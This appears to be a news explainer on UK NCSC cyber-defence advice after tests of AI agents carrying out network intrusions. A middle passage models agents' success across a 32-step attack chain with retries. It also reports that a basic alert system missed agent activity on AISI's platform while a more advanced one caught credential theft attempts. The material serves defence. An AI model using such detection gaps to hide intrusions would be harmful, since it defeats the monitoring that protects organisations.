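Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its advice, set out by Infosecurity Magazine, covers most stages of an intrusion. Organisations should give attackers fewer ways in by disconnecting services from the internet that don't need to be there, and protect access to the rest with identity systems or private company networks. They should know which systems are still connected and who is responsible for each. They should deal with vulnerabilities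 within hours, and take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them properly.

Other measures limit what an intruder can do after getting in. Passkeys replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, so there are fewer passwords to steal. Extra protection for administrators' accounts and machines makes it harder for an intruder to turn one foothold into control of the network.

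These measures can be useful without stopping every attack. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of 32 steps 97.6% of the time, and so completes the whole chain in 46% of its runs. If better defences lower its success rate per step to 90%, it completes the chain in only 3% of runs. But if the agent can retry each step once, the same defences lower its completion rate only from 98% to 72%. Better defences therefore work best alongside monitoring that catches the agent before it can try again.

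The NCSC recommends monitoring continuously and responding quickly to anything suspicious. The choice of tool can matter a good deal. During AISI's search of its own platform, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected network traffic.

According to the industry association techUK, the UK government recommends two starting points for businesses that don't know where to begin: its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers protection against the most common attacks, and the NCSC's free Early Warning service. The government also wants company boards to take responsibility for security.

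The rest of the NCSC's advice is about preparing for the intrusions that will succeed. Organisations should be able to isolate and restore compromised systems while essential services keep running. They should also keep tested backups and practise their response to an attack.
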